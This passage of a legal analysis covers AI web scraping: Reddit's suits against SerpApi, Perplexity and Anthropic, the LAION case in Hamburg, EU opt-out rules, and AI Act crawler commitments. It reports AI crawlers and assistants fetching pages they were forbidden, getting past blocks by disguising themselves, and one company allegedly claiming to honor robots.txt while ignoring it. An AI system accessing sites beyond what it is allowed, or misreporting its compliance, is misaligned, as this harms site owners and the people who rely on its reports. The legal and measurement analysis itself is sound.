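Reddit did better in its New York lawsuit against SerpApi and Perplexity. Judge Paul Engelmayer had accepted SearchGuard as an access control by July 31, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). SerpApi and Perplexity objected that anyone could read the same results in a browser. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer answered that a lock can distinguish between visitors, such as a door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents.

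The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Engelmayer distinguished the California case because Google had said little about its licenses with copyright owners, whereas Reddit described terms that required Google to guard against unauthorized access. Neither decision contradicts Stein's, because SearchGuard, unlike robots.txt, blocks visitors.

Engelmayer's reasoning also matters for AI companies that obtain pages through suppliers. He found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard by running queries through SerpApi's tool, so using a supplier was not enough to get Perplexity out of the case at this stage.

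For US site owners, the most useful evidence for a circumvention claim is a record of a visitor being refused and then getting in under a disguise, as Cloudflare described in its test of Perplexity. A block that checks only the user-agent string may be too weak to support a claim, since a visitor can pass it by changing the name it gives. The owner must also show harm. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) argue from the defendants' side that improper access alone may not be enough to sue in federal court. Reddit met this requirement by alleging lost licensing income and damage to its reputation, partly because scrapers can undermine its promise that users may delete their posts.

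### Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic

A website can bring a contract claim over scraping even if it had no technical barrier in place. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping posts to train Claude, alleging breach of its user agreement and four other violations of state law. It also alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honor robots.txt while ignoring it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that federal copyright law overrides such claims. This matters because fair use, the defense that has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, applies to copyright but not to contracts. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court, mainly because Reddit's agreement restricts how visitors use the site as well as what they copy. Her order describes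 Anthropic as bound by the agreement, but *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it decides only where the case is heard, and that Anthropic has yet to answer the allegations on their merits. Anthropic made the copyright argument again in August, and the state judge gave no indication of how he would rule, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026). The argument could still succeed, since Engelmayer dismissed two of Reddit's state-law claims against SerpApi and Perplexity on the same ground.

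### The EU's exception for text and data mining

EU law gives more weight to a copyright owner's refusal. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies, copy it without permission, even for profit, for text and data mining (automated analysis of text or data). This exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right. Under the directive, the appropriate way to reserve it for online material is by machine-readable means. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception, in Article 3, for scientific research by research organizations.

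A reservation under Article 4 removes the permission to copy, whether or not it stops a crawler. A company that copies the work anyway needs a license or another exception. Stein's objection that robots.txt is only a request doesn't apply here, because the directive requires only a request that machines can read.

The most important ruling so far on what counts as machine-readable involves LAION, a German non-profit that published a dataset of more than five billion image addresses with captions. In 2021, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check it against its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloads. Kneschke sued in Hamburg and lost in September 2024, when the regional court ruled that the research exception covered LAION. But the court thought the agency's written terms were probably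 a valid opt-out, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

On December 10, 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal but disagreed with the lower court about the terms. It held that a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, so LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the one for research. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) adds that the copyright owner must prove the reservation was machine-readable at the time of the copying. The court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

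Courts elsewhere in the EU have set different standards for reserving rights. In 2024, an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but it did not require a particular format. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban written on an ordinary web page, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2*. Neither case was about AI training.

The Hamburg court's reasoning may not protect a company that downloads a picture today, because a court could reasonably decide that prose has become machine-readable since 2021. For ScrapeBench, GPT-5.2 labeled websites' terms almost exactly as Imperial and colleagues did by hand.

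Software has more trouble finding a site's written terms than reading them, however. About 30% of the ScrapeBench sites blocked the researchers' software from every page, including the terms, so the researchers had to collect the terms by hand. Robots.txt, by contrast, has a fixed address and a fixed syntax. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees with the Hamburg court, owners who object only in their terms, as many in ScrapeBench's sample did, would be taking a considerable risk in the EU.

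### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The copyright directive leaves copyright owners to discover the copying and sue. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 of the directive. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025.

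Companies can show that they meet this duty by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Measure 1.3, as reproduced by ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, commits signatories to using crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. That standard describes itself as voluntary, but following it is now part of how companies demonstrate compliance with a law. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* explains that Measure 1.2 separately commits signatories not to circumvent effective technical protections.

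The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not ByteDance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but they must show in some other way that their policy is adequate.

Signing doesn't predict behavior very well. Meta didn't sign, yet its training crawler obeyed robots.txt in the San Diego and Chicago test, and the assistant from Mistral, which did sign, fetched a disallowed page in July 2026.

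Mistral's fetch may not have broken the commitment. Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that collect data for text and data mining and for training general-purpose models. A fetcher that opens one page to answer a user's question is arguably outside it, as long as the company doesn't train on the page. OpenAI could therefore exempt ChatGPT-User from robots.txt and still keep its promise about GPTBot.

The commitment covers crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, but it also has a gap for data collected independently. A company that downloads an existing archive, such as Common Crawl's, has not necessarily commissioned the crawling. Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act* notes that ordinary copyright law still applies to such material.

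The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) observes that using robots.txt to reserve a legal right is controversial because it was not designed for that purpose.

The Code names only robots.txt, but it also commits signatories to respect other suitable protocols. From December 2025 to January 2026, the Commission consulted on which to include in a list of generally agreed signals. Candidates include the TDM Reservation Protocol, designed for Article 4, and C2PA, which attaches origin information to media files, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. After the consultation, the Commission planned to seek agreement among the interested groups, publish the list and update it at least every two years, CMS reports.

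Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

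### What each claim needs as proof

Suppose that a newspaper disallows an invented crawler, ExampleBot, on March 1. On March 5, its log shows a request for an article from an address that ExampleBot's operator has published. The request came well after any cached copy of robots.txt should have expired, so it is good evidence that ExampleBot broke the rule. What it is worth legally depends on the claim:

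| Legal route | What someone has to prove | What the log supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US circumvention claim | An effective barrier, a way around it, and harm | Very little, because the server never refused the request | The barrier and the harm |
| US contract claim | A binding agreement, a breach and harm | Evidence of the breach, if the agreement prohibits such visits | The operator's acceptance of the agreement |
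| EU copyright claim | Copying of a protected work after a valid reservation | The date of the copy and who made it | Ownership of the article, a copy of robots.txt from March 5, and the lack of another exception |
| AI Act enforcement | No adequate policy, or a policy that the company doesn't follow | One apparent failure to follow it | The policy and the company's internal records |

The measurements above are most useful for the last two routes. An EU copyright claim depends heavily on dates, and archived robots.txt files like those Cui and colleagues collected can show which rights an owner had reserved on a given day. Their test for memorized text would be much less useful in court, because OpenAI and Google could have collected the articles before the bans.

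The exact wording of the file also matters. Cui and colleagues found misplaced rules in the file for Mashable, one of the Ziff Davis sites, and a defendant would point out a mistake like that.

To enforce the AI Act, the Commission could run the paired-page test on training crawlers instead of assistants. A single violation might be a bug, but if a crawler repeatedly fetched disallowed pages from sites in several countries, the Commission would have good reason to demand the company's crawl records. Those records could also show whether the company trained on the pages. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary usually won't show whether a particular article was used.

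### Penalties and changes in behavior

None of the cases above has ended in a penalty for disregarding robots.txt. Stein dismissed the claim that relied on the file, no court has decided whether Anthropic ignored Reddit's robots.txt, and LAION won its case. The list is not complete. For example, *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* (Caldero, 2026) directs publishers to rulings against Meta in Brazil and Norway.

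The measurements in the preceding sections also don't show whether crawlers changed their behavior when the AI Act's duty took effect. Liu and colleagues finished their test five months before that date. TollBit's series spans the date, but it can't isolate the law's effect, partly because it includes user-triggered fetchers, which the duty may not cover.

The legal warnings in ScrapeBench are only indirect evidence of how companies respond to the law, because they show how models respond to a sentence about it. A company deciding how to program its crawler weighs a possible fine against the value of the data.

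Researchers could use the August 2, 2027 deadline for older models to measure the law's effect properly. They could set up identical test sites, keep robots.txt unchanged, and record how often each training crawler fetches disallowed pages before and after the date. Crawlers whose operators offer no models in the EU would serve as a comparison. If only the crawlers covered by the law began fetching fewer disallowed pages, the law would be a likely cause.
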